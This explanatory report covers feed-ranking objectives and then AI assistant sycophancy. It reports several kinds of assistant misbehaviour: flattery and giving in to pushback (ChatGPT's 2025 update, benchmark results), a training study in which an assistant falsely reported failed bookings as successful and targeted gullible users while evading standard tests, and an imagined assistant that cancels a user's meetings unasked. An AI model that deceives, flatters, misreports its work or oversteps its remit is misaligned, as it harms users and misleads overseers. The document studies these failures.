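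In the model, a platform repeatedly shows a user two items, and the user picks one or does something else. Popular items are worth 1 to everybody, and doing something else is worth 0. Niche items are worth −1 to most people and a great deal to a few fans. If p is the fraction of users who are fans, a niche item is worth (1 − p)/p to each fan, which makes its average value across all users zero. With one fan per 1,000 users, the item is worth 999 to each fan. Each option's value also varies randomly from round to round, so people don't always make the same choice.

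Engagement counts every chosen item as 1. When a platform shows two popular items, users choose one of them 84% of the time. When it shows one popular item and one niche item, users who aren't fans of the niche item choose one only 76% of the time. Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans are rare enough, a platform that maximises engagement never shows a niche item, so it never learns who the fans are.

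Their alternative, PEAR, starts by showing each user one popular and one niche item. After every choice, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the user is a fan. If that probability falls below its starting value, PEAR switches permanently to popular items. Otherwise, it shows another mixed pair. Fans almost always pick the niche item, so they keep seeing mixed pairs. Other people pick it only 9% of the time, and PEAR stops showing them mixed pairs the first time they pick the popular item, after 1.1 rounds on average.

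For very small p, the table compares PEAR with showing only popular items. The loss depends on how much weight the platform gives to later rounds.

| Weight of each round compared with the one before | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the first round counts) | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

The two columns differ because a click on a fan's favourite item adds no more to engagement than any other click. When PEAR finds the one fan in 1,000 users, that person's chance of choosing an item rises from 84% to nearly 100%, while their utility per round rises from 1.9 to 999. Averaged over all 1,000 users, utility per round rises from 1.9 to about 2.9. The loss of engagement comes almost entirely from the short trial, so it matters little to a platform that expects users to stay for hundreds of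 rounds.

The 53% gain is an average, and nearly all of it goes to the fans. The other 999 users get slightly less value than before during the trial and gain nothing afterwards. Fans in the model also become more enthusiastic as they become rarer, because the average value of niche items is held at zero. A real listener's enthusiasm for obscure jazz presumably has a limit. If popular items were worth 3 instead of 1, the long-run gain would fall to 27%.

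PEAR requires the platform to know in advance what popular items are worth and how tastes for niche items vary, so Besbes and colleagues simulated a simpler policy, DICE, that doesn't need this information. DICE shows mixed pairs for a fixed number of rounds and then shows only the type the user chose more often. It still produced large gains in utility with little loss of engagement under less extreme distributions of taste, provided that few users liked niche items and the platform was patient.

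Both policies assume that people choose what is best for them and that their tastes stay the same. The model doesn't account for impulsive choices, so if someone compulsively picked gambling videos, PEAR would treat the choices as a true preference and keep recommending the videos. There is also no field test. The practical suggestion is modest, though, since a feed that shows many items at once can include one unusual item without losing many clicks.

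### Predicting survey answers

A ranking formula can also include predicted answers to surveys. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues already used surveys about individual items, as YouTube does.

Survey answers are scarce, so Meta uses them to train only a small extra layer for Facebook Reels. This layer takes as inputs the main model's existing predictions of viewing, likes and other behaviour. The system modestly boosts videos with high predicted scores and demotes those with low ones. It also uses the layer's predictions to help choose candidates before the final ranking.

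Even so, the predictions are often weak. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for roughly 4% of the variation. They can still improve a feed on average over many thousands of choices. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political content partly by predicted answers to a "worth your time" question, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

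The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Suppose a platform asks 200 heavy users and 800 light users about a video, and gets 20 answers from each group. If 80% of the heavy users and 40% of the light users who answer approve, the raw average is 60%. Weighting each group by the number of users asked gives 48%. Meta makes this kind of correction, but it works only for differences the platform has recorded. If annoyed users skip the question more often than contented users of the same age, region and level of activity, the corrected figure will still be too high.

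Timing creates a similar difficulty. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked viewers questions immediately after a video, while their experience and emotional response were fresh. This reduces memory errors, but the answers may reflect a mood that passes within minutes. Asking the next day would avoid that problem, but many people would have forgotten the video.

The wording of survey questions also affects the answers. Several workshop participants said it was hard to get anything but a 4 or a 5 on five-point scales, because "worth your time" is easy to satisfy. YouTube addressed this with one unfavourable option, "not good", and four favourable ones that rose to "absolutely outstanding". People also answer differently when asked whether a post would make other people angry than when asked whether it makes them angry themselves.

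Every survey question interrupts a user, and a platform must ask more of them if it needs separate samples for different subjects. Some platforms found that the same prediction model performed differently on posts about cats and posts about politics.

A company must also decide which question to ask. Bakhshi and colleagues at Meta compared three questions in 18 countries, with between 58,000 and 77,000 answers to each. The questions were how well a video matched the viewer's interests, whether it had been worth their time, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. The team preferred the third because it best predicted whether people came back the next day. In A/B tests, ranking with predicted answers to this question increased engagement and retention and reduced exposure to low-quality content.

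Answers to this question identify videos that bring people back, including people who already open the app more than they would like. So an operator can rank by survey answers instead of clicks and still have chosen the survey for its effect on how much people use the app.

### Ranking by chosen values

Designers can instead start from a list of qualities that people want in a feed. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray and colleagues compiled 32 values from earlier lists, a workshop and other research, including a large BBC study of its users. The values include entertainment, mental health, privacy, accuracy and tradition. Many of them conflict. For example, a platform that infers a user's illness may be able to offer useful information early, but only by invading their privacy.

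Users could settle such conflicts themselves. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that uses language models to score posts on 78 qualities, such as wisdom and usefulness. Users then reorder their feeds by the qualities they choose. Language models make this practical because nobody has to label millions of posts by hand. But users have to know what to ask for, and the scores depend on how the model interprets qualities such as wisdom.

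Most people would probably never open the settings. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal Meta document about a control that hides the number of likes on posts. Only 0.72% of people turned it on when it was off by default, but 35% left it on when it was on by default. So whoever chooses the default ranking decides for most users, whether the default sets a weight for a value or a minimum level.

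*Bridging-based ranking* sets a default meant to be acceptable to opposing groups by favouring posts that people approve of across a divide. Suppose 60% of left-leaning readers and 4% of right-leaning readers would approve of one post, while 30% of each group would approve of another. If the groups are the same size, the first post has more approval overall, by 32% to 30%. A bridging rule that scores each post by its approval rate in the less enthusiastic group puts the second ahead, by 30% to 4%.

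X (formerly Twitter) has used this idea to select the Community Notes that users write to correct misleading posts. According to Engadget's *X tests... centrism*, X began a pilot in 2025 that asked a small group of users for their opinions of posts, to build an algorithm that finds posts liked by people with different perspectives.

A bridging rule has to specify which divide matters, and one based on political parties will miss conflicts over religion or age. A bridging rule may also hide posts about a problem that affects only one group, because nobody else has a reason to approve of them, and it can promote false posts if both sides approve of them.

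The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the six-month trial on X, Facebook and Reddit by Stray and colleagues, tested several forms of bridging. One version, Diverse Approval, replaced posts about political and social issues with others that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable. It had no clear effect on polarisation or on time spent on Facebook or Reddit. It reduced time spent on X, whereas the other four versions appeared to increase it.

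A second version moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, but it did not clearly reduce polarisation either. The version that also moved down insults and moral outrage did reduce it. The difference between these two versions was not statistically significant, so it is uncertain how much moving these down added.

Across all five versions, use fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit. People's trust in others rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. Their well-being and their empathy for opponents did not change, and neither did their knowledge of the news, even though one version added news to their feeds. The results support the claim that better ranking slightly improves relations between political groups, but not that it makes people feel better in general.

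Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a whole platform adopted such a ranking, because journalists, politicians and other creators would adapt to it. That is plausible, since publishers adapted when Facebook's ranking gave points for comments. But some creators would also learn to imitate the qualities the classifier rewards.

A 2026 experiment by Jason Burton and colleagues compared bridging with engagement ranking under more controlled conditions. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, 500 Americans first voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Another 1,000 gave their views on the topics before and after reading feeds of three posts. Bridging brought liberals and conservatives closer together in some cases. Another ranking was designed to promote posts likely to make the group's judgements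 more accurate, and it improved accuracy compared with both random and engagement-based ranking.

Seeing posts approved by their own political side left people with the most polarised and least accurate beliefs, yet they rated those posts as more insightful. Surveying people about each post would therefore have favoured the feed that misled them. The experiment used three-post feeds, so it can't show whether people would keep using a platform that ranked posts differently, and it did not measure well-being.

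### The BBC's recommenders

The BBC has less commercial reason than a social media company to maximise engagement because British households fund it mainly through a licence fee. Its charter also requires it to inform, educate and entertain. It recommends from its own catalogue, so editors have already checked each item. Software can still combine items badly, for example by placing a light-hearted programme beside a report on a death.

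In 2023, the BBC's recommendation team had no formula for public service value and relied on people's judgement instead. Data scientists chose a promising algorithm and explained its drawbacks, such as showing less of the catalogue in exchange for greater accuracy. Editors then assembled a test set that included legally sensitive, political and distressing stories, rated the prototype's suggestions on a scale and added written comments. The data scientists adjusted the algorithm and added rules that blocked unsuitable items, and the team repeated the process until the ratings were high enough. The recommender had to maintain its quality for several weeks before the public saw it.

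This procedure catches faults that clicks can't reveal, but it is slow, and editors can examine only a sample of what millions of people will see. They also judge what the public should be offered, which may differ from what a particular user would value. Once a recommender was live, the BBC still measured its success by *click-through rate*, the share of recommendations that people clicked. The team knew this was a poor measure of how well a recommender served the BBC's purposes and was looking for better measures.

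### Why platforms adopt little of this

*Ranking by Engagement* (2023) argues that platform leaders care most about long-run retention, usually measured by the number of daily users, and would give up a lot of engagement to increase it. On this account, a platform will adopt a measure of value for commercial reasons if it brings people back. This fits Meta's preference for a survey question about returning, and Cunningham and colleagues' finding that most platforms already give substantial weight to some measure of quality.

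Ranking by value can take months or years to benefit retention. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but recovered within three months. Facebook removed several quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, those users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. Tests before a launch usually last one or two weeks, so a company may reject a change that would have benefited it later.

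Longer tests would correct that mistake, but they would not help with changes that users value but that make them visit less. A feed that helps people stop when they mean to may be one such change. Some platforms also earn more from particular suggestions. A hotel site, for example, can raise its commission by recommending slightly more expensive rooms (Jannach, 2022, *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems*).

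The BBC kept using click-through rate because it had no good measure of what it wanted, so the commercial explanation doesn't fit its case. Commercial platforms have the same difficulty. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare users of its "meaningful social interactions" ranking with a group that had gone six months without the recent changes. It found no difference in general well-being, although it had used research on well-being to justify the new objective.

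By a standard calculation, an experiment needs about 6,300 survey answers in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and about 157,000 in each group for an effect of 0.01. Even improvements in retention are hard to attribute to a single change. Jannach cites Netflix, where so many customers already stay that detecting an improvement takes a very large sample.

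Platforms cannot simply put well-being into their ranking formulas and optimise it, because the available measures of it are poor. That is a weaker excuse for the largest companies, which have enough users to run long experiments and survey people about more than one video at a time. They could at least use the results to reject harmful changes, though this would sometimes mean fewer visits.

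## ChatGPT's April 2025 update and training on user approval

ChatGPT users can rate one reply at a time with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, much as viewers answer Meta's Reels survey about one video at a time. In April 2025, OpenAI gave these ratings a new role in training ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people so much that OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

Shortly after the update, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said the model had not only praised people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

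### What changed in the update

In the last stage of ChatGPT's training, the score for each answer combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour, much as the weights in X's recommender shape its feed.

The update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, included fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembers about a user, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

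An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.20 points more than a flattering one, and each of three changes adds 0.08 to the flattering answer's score. Any one change leaves the honest answer 0.12 ahead, and any two leave it 0.04 ahead. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.04, so training makes flattery more likely.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It gave no weights for the individual changes and described no test that removed them one at a time, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. It also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

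### Why OpenAI released it

Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model through fixed sets of test questions, checked its safety, had expert staff talk to it and A/B tested it with a small number of users. The model generally did well on the test questions, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. Staff had discussed that risk for some time, but none of the tests required for a launch measured it.

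OpenAI chose to release the update because its test results were good, despite a few people's unease. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding the fault. It recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and how much they used the product. The new reward signal had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, so a good result could mean either that the model was better or that it had learned to please users.

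OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality faults, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to testers' judgement and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight in training and let users choose among several personalities.

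Outsiders can check only some of this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on an August update to ChatGPT, gives results for mental health and emotional reliance but has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may test for sycophancy without publishing the results.

### Approval now and regret later

Suppose 100 people ask an assistant whether to quit their jobs tomorrow without another job lined up. If it encourages them, 70 give a thumbs-up and 10 a thumbs-down. If it advises them to find another job first, 50 give a thumbs-up and 20 a thumbs-down. If each thumbs-up counts as 1 and each thumbs-down as −1, encouragement scores 60 and caution scores 30.

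Three months later, 40 of the people it encouraged regret quitting. The training would be the same if 5 or 95 of them did, because people rated the reply before they knew how the advice would turn out.

A developer could ask people again after three months, but by then many other conversations, their luck and their friends would also have affected the outcome. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a *credit-assignment problem*, in which it is hard to work out which earlier action deserves credit for a late result. Delayed answers are few and noisy, so training tends to follow the plentiful immediate ones.

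Paid raters, whose choices train an ordinary reward model, can't see the consequences either. But they usually judge advice about somebody else's life, while a user judges a reply about their own plan and may want to hear that it is good.

The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* describes an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. In rare cases, the conversations undermined people's ability to make their own decisions, and those people at first rated them positively. A system trained on those ratings would learn to have more such conversations.

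Researchers disagree about how much of assistants' sycophancy comes from preference data. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes that preference data is the source, and a model may also learn sycophancy from its pretraining text. Even if approval ratings did not create sycophancy, they can make it worse.

### An experiment with simulated users

Before the ChatGPT incident, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) had tested what an assistant learns when user approval is its only reward. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the assistant's replies. Training then made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The researchers repeated this cycle until the ratings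 stopped rising.

The experiment covered four kinds of conversation, with 128,000 different starting points:

- **Therapy.** Users said they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and rewarded the assistant for supporting them. It learned to encourage them and even offered practical tips.
- **Booking.** Users asked for a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they could not see. They tended to give poor ratings if the assistant mentioned the error. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to continue as if it had not yet tried, or to talk the user out of the trip.
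- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.
- **Politics.** Users revealed their opinions in their questions. The assistant learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion.

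These behaviours appeared within a few cycles. They also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has more than three times as many parameters as the Llama model.

Not everyone would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two groups of users. "Gameable" users had backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and they rewarded harmful encouragement. The others had backgrounds suggesting independence, and gave more sensible ratings. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to identify them and give them harmful encouragement while treating the rest properly. It did so even when their descriptions did not say they were gullible.

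Some invented approval rates show why training favours giving harmful encouragement only to gameable users. Suppose sound advice pleases 70% of ordinary users and 30% of gameable ones, while harmful encouragement pleases 10% and 90% respectively. If 2% of users are gameable, giving everyone sound advice earns 69.2% approval, and giving everyone harmful encouragement earns 11.6%. Giving harmful encouragement to the gameable users and sound advice to the rest earns 70.4%. An A/B test that recorded average approval would show this as a small improvement over giving everyone sound advice.

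Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the change either. When 2% of the users in training were gameable, the trained assistant scored no differently from the original model. The tests didn't contain the cues that triggered the harmful replies.

The researchers also had the trained assistant write out its reasoning before it answered. The assistant almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, although the training had not rewarded the reasoning. A developer reading this reasoning might find a caring explanation for telling someone to take drugs.

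The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried helped only partly.

### What simulated users can and can't show

A simulation can show how training on a given pattern of ratings changes a model, but not how many people would give those ratings, because the researchers decided that when they wrote the simulated users' instructions. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic, since everyone who takes up the harmful activity enjoys it.

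The 2% result weakens this objection because it requires only that a few people reward harmful replies and that the model can identify them from what they write. The booking result doesn't depend on gullible users, since nobody can accurately rate an error they can't see.

A more serious limit is that the assistant in the experiment had no goal other than user approval. OpenAI combines user approval with signals for correctness and safety, which might prevent the worst behaviour. These signals did not prevent sycophancy in the April update, but neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions the kind of targeting seen in the experiment.

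Repeating the experiment on vulnerable people would be expensive and hard to justify ethically. Williams and colleagues point to a lower-stakes study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which real people judged answers to factual and programming questions. Training on their feedback led models to mislead them about whether the answers were right.

Tests with simulated users and tests with real ones can also give different results for the same model. OpenAI's August 2026 report describes tests of ChatGPT with simulated users who deliberately made conversations difficult. In conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that complied with its policies fell from 96.7% in the June version of the previous model to 90.1% in the new one. The company saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the new model on real users. The simulation may have exposed failures too rare for the live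 test to detect, or the failures may have occurred in conversations that real people do not have. OpenAI said it would investigate.

### Flattering advice about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how sycophantic advice affects people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done. On general questions about personal matters, the models did so 47% more often than human advisers. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

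In the first of two experiments that followed, 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel from the forum and read a single AI reply that either supported or criticised them. In the second, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the person's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified.

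Participants then rated how right they had been, and whether they should apologise, try to make things better or change something about themselves. The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were with the sycophantic AI.

| Rating | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the AI's replies | +9% | +9% |
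| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

In people's own quarrels, willingness to repair the relationship fell by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.75). The effects were similar across personalities and levels of experience with AI. Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which may partly explain the effects.

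*Science* published the study in 2026. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), the published version had more than 2,400 participants and also found that people trusted the sycophantic model more and were more likely to return to it. Participants called the two kinds of AI objective at the same rate, so they apparently did not notice the flattery. The models seldom told people directly that they were right, and tended to express approval in neutral, academic language.

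The experiments give qualified support to the claim that people like flattering advice. Each person saw only one kind of AI, so the preference is inferred by comparing two groups' ratings. The evidence for dependence, a term in the preprint's title, is that people said they would use the AI again. The researchers did not check whether they did, or whether they apologised to anyone.

The comparison may also exaggerate the harm. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed people about as often as commercial models do, but the other had instructions to find fault with them. The experiments didn't include a group without a chatbot, so they can't show how much of the gap came from flattery rather than criticism.

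### Evidence that advice can help despite flattery

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger or forecasting the stock market. People said which way they were leaning and then decided, either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

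The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet people with opposite leanings who used it ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone, not further apart as we would expect if flattery had strengthened their leanings. In tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that it gave people enough new information to outweigh its bias.

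Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 other researchers, and 82% had expected the chatbot to push people apart. The more sycophantic version weakened the benefit, but its users ended up no further apart than people who had no chatbot.

Participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again. This appears to contradict Cheng and colleagues, who compared criticism with roughly the level of flattery found in commercial models. But Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary model with one far more sycophantic than those on the market. People may like the amount of agreement they get now without wanting more.

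The subject of the advice probably matters too, because a chatbot can give an investor new information about risk but has only one side's account of a quarrel. Conlon and Schwardmann's results are therefore good evidence against the view that sycophantic advice generally distorts decisions, but much weaker evidence that it does no harm in personal conflicts.

### How sycophantic current models are

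The best figures on sycophancy in everyday use come from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Anthropic used a Claude model to grade about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A conversation counted as sycophantic if Claude, for example, dropped a position under pressure or gave undeserved praise. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships, 38% of those about spirituality, and 18% of those in which users pushed back. Anthropic checked only a small part of the grading by hand.

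Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship problems that imitated the ways users push back. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. The test made both models continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, which makes it demanding but may also exaggerate the improvement. Many other things changed between the two versions, so Anthropic does not attribute the whole improvement to the new training.

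Tests designed to provoke sycophancy give much higher rates. In *FIGS* (2026), a multi-turn conversation test, with an ordinary prompt Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash failed in 64% of cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 54% and its newer GPT-6 Astra in 27%. The most severe failures made up 21% of cases for Gemini, 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3% for GPT-6 Astra. Giving in to pressure was the most common fault in every model.

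*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined that fault over longer conversations. A language model played a user who was sure of something false and gave a new argument for it at each turn, for up to 25 turns. The test had 100 questions that assumed a false claim and 100 requests for advice that assumed a stereotype. The table shows how often each tested model had asserted the false claim or stereotype by the fifth turn and by the 25th.

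| Model | False fact, 5 turns | False fact, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false facts include the 2% to 8% of questions that the model did not answer correctly even at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the answers, which may have affected its result. Few users would argue the same point for 25 turns, so the test measures how long a model can maintain its position rather than how often it gives in during ordinary use.

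Most of these failures occurred even though the model had the correct answer. The researchers analysed replies in which a model gave in and its reasoning was readable. In 50% to 89% of them, the reasoning still contained the correct position. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek's model correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but agreed with the user at the 12th turn. Its reasoning described the agreement as a lie and included a plan to correct it, but the reply left the correction out. Emotional appeals were the most effective tactic, weakening the model's position in 44% of the turns that used them.

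It is harder to say how far sycophancy has fallen since 2025, because these tests define it differently. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) found rates of 11% for Gemini models, 12% for GPT models and 40% for models from the French company Mistral. It also found that more capable models were less sycophantic. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found that social sycophancy differed between chat apps and the interfaces that developers use, so a score from one may not apply to the other.

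Comparisons that use the same test across several model generations are more informative, and they show uneven progress. Anthropic's audit scores sycophancy from 1 to 10, and *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that the average fell from 1.77 for Claude Opus 5 to 1.60 for Opus 5.5. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average for Google's Gemini rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend over time.

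Some newer models are therefore much less sycophantic than their predecessors, but the industry has not improved steadily. Even the better models often give in to a persistent user.

### Users who wanted the warmer model back

After restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o, OpenAI planned to retire the model when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users objected, many because they found the replacement cold, and the company kept GPT-4o available until February 2026. Silberling (2026) reports in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy and had featured in several lawsuits over self-harm and delusions.

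The complaints are evidence that warmth isn't always a fault. Someone who talks to an assistant every evening may value its friendliness in itself, and removing it makes the product worse for that person. But people who complain about losing a model are unlikely to represent all its users. They also can't easily tell how much of what they miss was kindness and how much was unearned agreement, since the participants in Cheng and colleagues' study thought the flattering AI was objective.

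Anderson and colleagues attribute the complaints about both flattery and coldness to assistants having a single default role, and propose an optional mode designed for long-term well-being. Asking for a stricter assistant can produce a cold one. *FIGS* also measured how often models failed to give people validation they deserved. A prompt that asked for a factual style cut GPT-5.6 Sol's sycophancy failures from 54% to 7%, but raised its validation failures from 1% to 25%. With a more carefully written prompt, GPT-6 Astra was sycophantic in 8% of cases and gave validation in all 110 cases where it was deserved.

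## Personal assistants and users whose goals conflict

The politics blog Duck of Minerva describes an imaginary "BFF app", a personal assistant meant to act as its user's best friend. The app infers that the user is stressed and wants more free time, so it clears their diary, including meetings they need to attend. When the user asks for directions to lunch with a friend, the app reasons that they don't need any more friends and sends them somewhere remote.

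An assistant that cancels a meeting to reduce a user's stress may be right about the stress, but it is ignoring the user's other goals. Users can ignore a bad post from a feed that makes the same mistake, but an assistant with access to their calendar can cancel the meeting before they find out.

The blog post argues that developers who talk about aligning AI with "the user's values" usually mean the user's preferences, and that an assistant also needs to understand other people's rights and when to refuse a request. That understanding would help with a user who wanted to hurt somebody, but it helps less in the diary example, because wanting a rest and wanting to keep a job are both reasonable.

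### How a user's goals come into conflict

A present wish can conflict with a long-term goal. For example, someone saving for a deposit on a flat might see an expensive coat and ask an assistant for reasons to buy it. Under the two-selves model of scrolling, this would count as a lapse, and the assistant could help by mentioning the deposit.

Two lasting goals can conflict even when nobody is giving in to temptation. For example, a parent may want to be home by six and also want a promotion that requires evening work. More self-control wouldn't help, because the parent consistently wants both, and a reminder of one goal would only tilt the decision towards it.

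A user's safety can conflict with a companion's wishes. For example, a woman with a severe peanut allergy might ask where to take her partner, who loves dishes made with peanuts. The partner's wishes matter, but they don't make the meal safe for her.

Users' goals also change. A user might ask an assistant in January to help them save for a flat, but by June would rather spend the money on going back to university. An assistant that remembers everything may keep holding the user to the January plan, while one that remembers little may mistake a bad mood for a change of plan. The assistant may also have caused the change. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, warn that repeated conversations with a chatbot can shift a user's goals and beliefs, and that persuasion spread over many sessions is harder to detect than persuasion within one.

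### One evening and three goals

Suppose a user who wants to enjoy themselves, save money and sleep well asks an assistant what to do on a Thursday evening. The assistant scores three options out of ten on each goal. The last three columns show each option's total when enjoyment has 30%, 50% or 70% of the weight and the other two goals share the rest equally.

| Option | Enjoyment | Savings | Sleep | Total at 30% | Total at 50% | Total at 70% |
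|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late concert | 9 | 2 | 2 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Dinner at a friend's | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Night in | 3 | 10 | 9 | 7.6 | 6.3 | 5.0 |

If w is the weight on enjoyment, the totals are

concert = 2 + 7w

dinner = 7 − w

night in = 9.5 − 6.5w

The night in ranks first if w is below 0.455, dinner if w is between 0.455 and 0.625, and the concert if w is above 0.625. The same accurate scores can therefore lead to any of the three recommendations.

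The assistant could instead require a minimum score on every goal. A minimum of 5 leaves only dinner, because the concert fails on savings and sleep and the night in fails on enjoyment. Nobody then has to decide how many points of sleep are worth one point of enjoyment, but somebody still has to pick the minimum. A minimum of 3 would also let the night in pass, so the assistant would need weights to choose between it and dinner, while a minimum of 7 would rule out every option.

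Minimums can also select an option that no set of weights would choose. Suppose the friend is a poor host and dinner scores 5 on every goal. Dinner is still the only option that meets a minimum of 5 on each. But the average scores for one concert and one night in are 6 for enjoyment, 6 for savings and 5.5 for sleep, which are better than the scores for two dinners on every goal.

The period over which a minimum applies therefore matters as much as its level. A minimum for savings can reasonably apply to a whole month, since a cheap week makes up for an expensive night. Lost sleep is harder to make up. For an allergy, the minimum has to apply to every meal, because a month of safe meals does not make up for one dangerous one.

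### Who sets the numbers, and when to ask

The goals belong to the user, so the user should have the main say over how they are weighted. Few people could state a weight of 0.4 for enjoyment, so an assistant would probably have to infer it. If someone regularly chooses dinner when all three options are available, their weight on enjoyment is presumably between 0.455 and 0.625. This inference relies on revealed preference, which can mislead when people regret their choices. Someone who goes to four late concerts and regrets three of them will look as if they care little about sleep.

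Minimums are easier to state. A user can tell an assistant never to book anything that ends after eleven on a work night, or never to let their savings fall below a certain sum. As with feeds, most users will probably keep the provider's default numbers.

An assistant doesn't need to ask if every plausible answer leads to the same recommendation. If it knows that w is between 0.2 and 0.4, the night in is best throughout that range. If w could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.55, either the night in or dinner could be best, but the wrong choice between them loses less than 0.6 points, which may not justify an interruption. If the assistant knows nothing about w, the concert could fall as much as 7.5 points short of the best option, the night in 6 points, and dinner 3 points. Dinner is then the cautious guess, and asking is much more useful.

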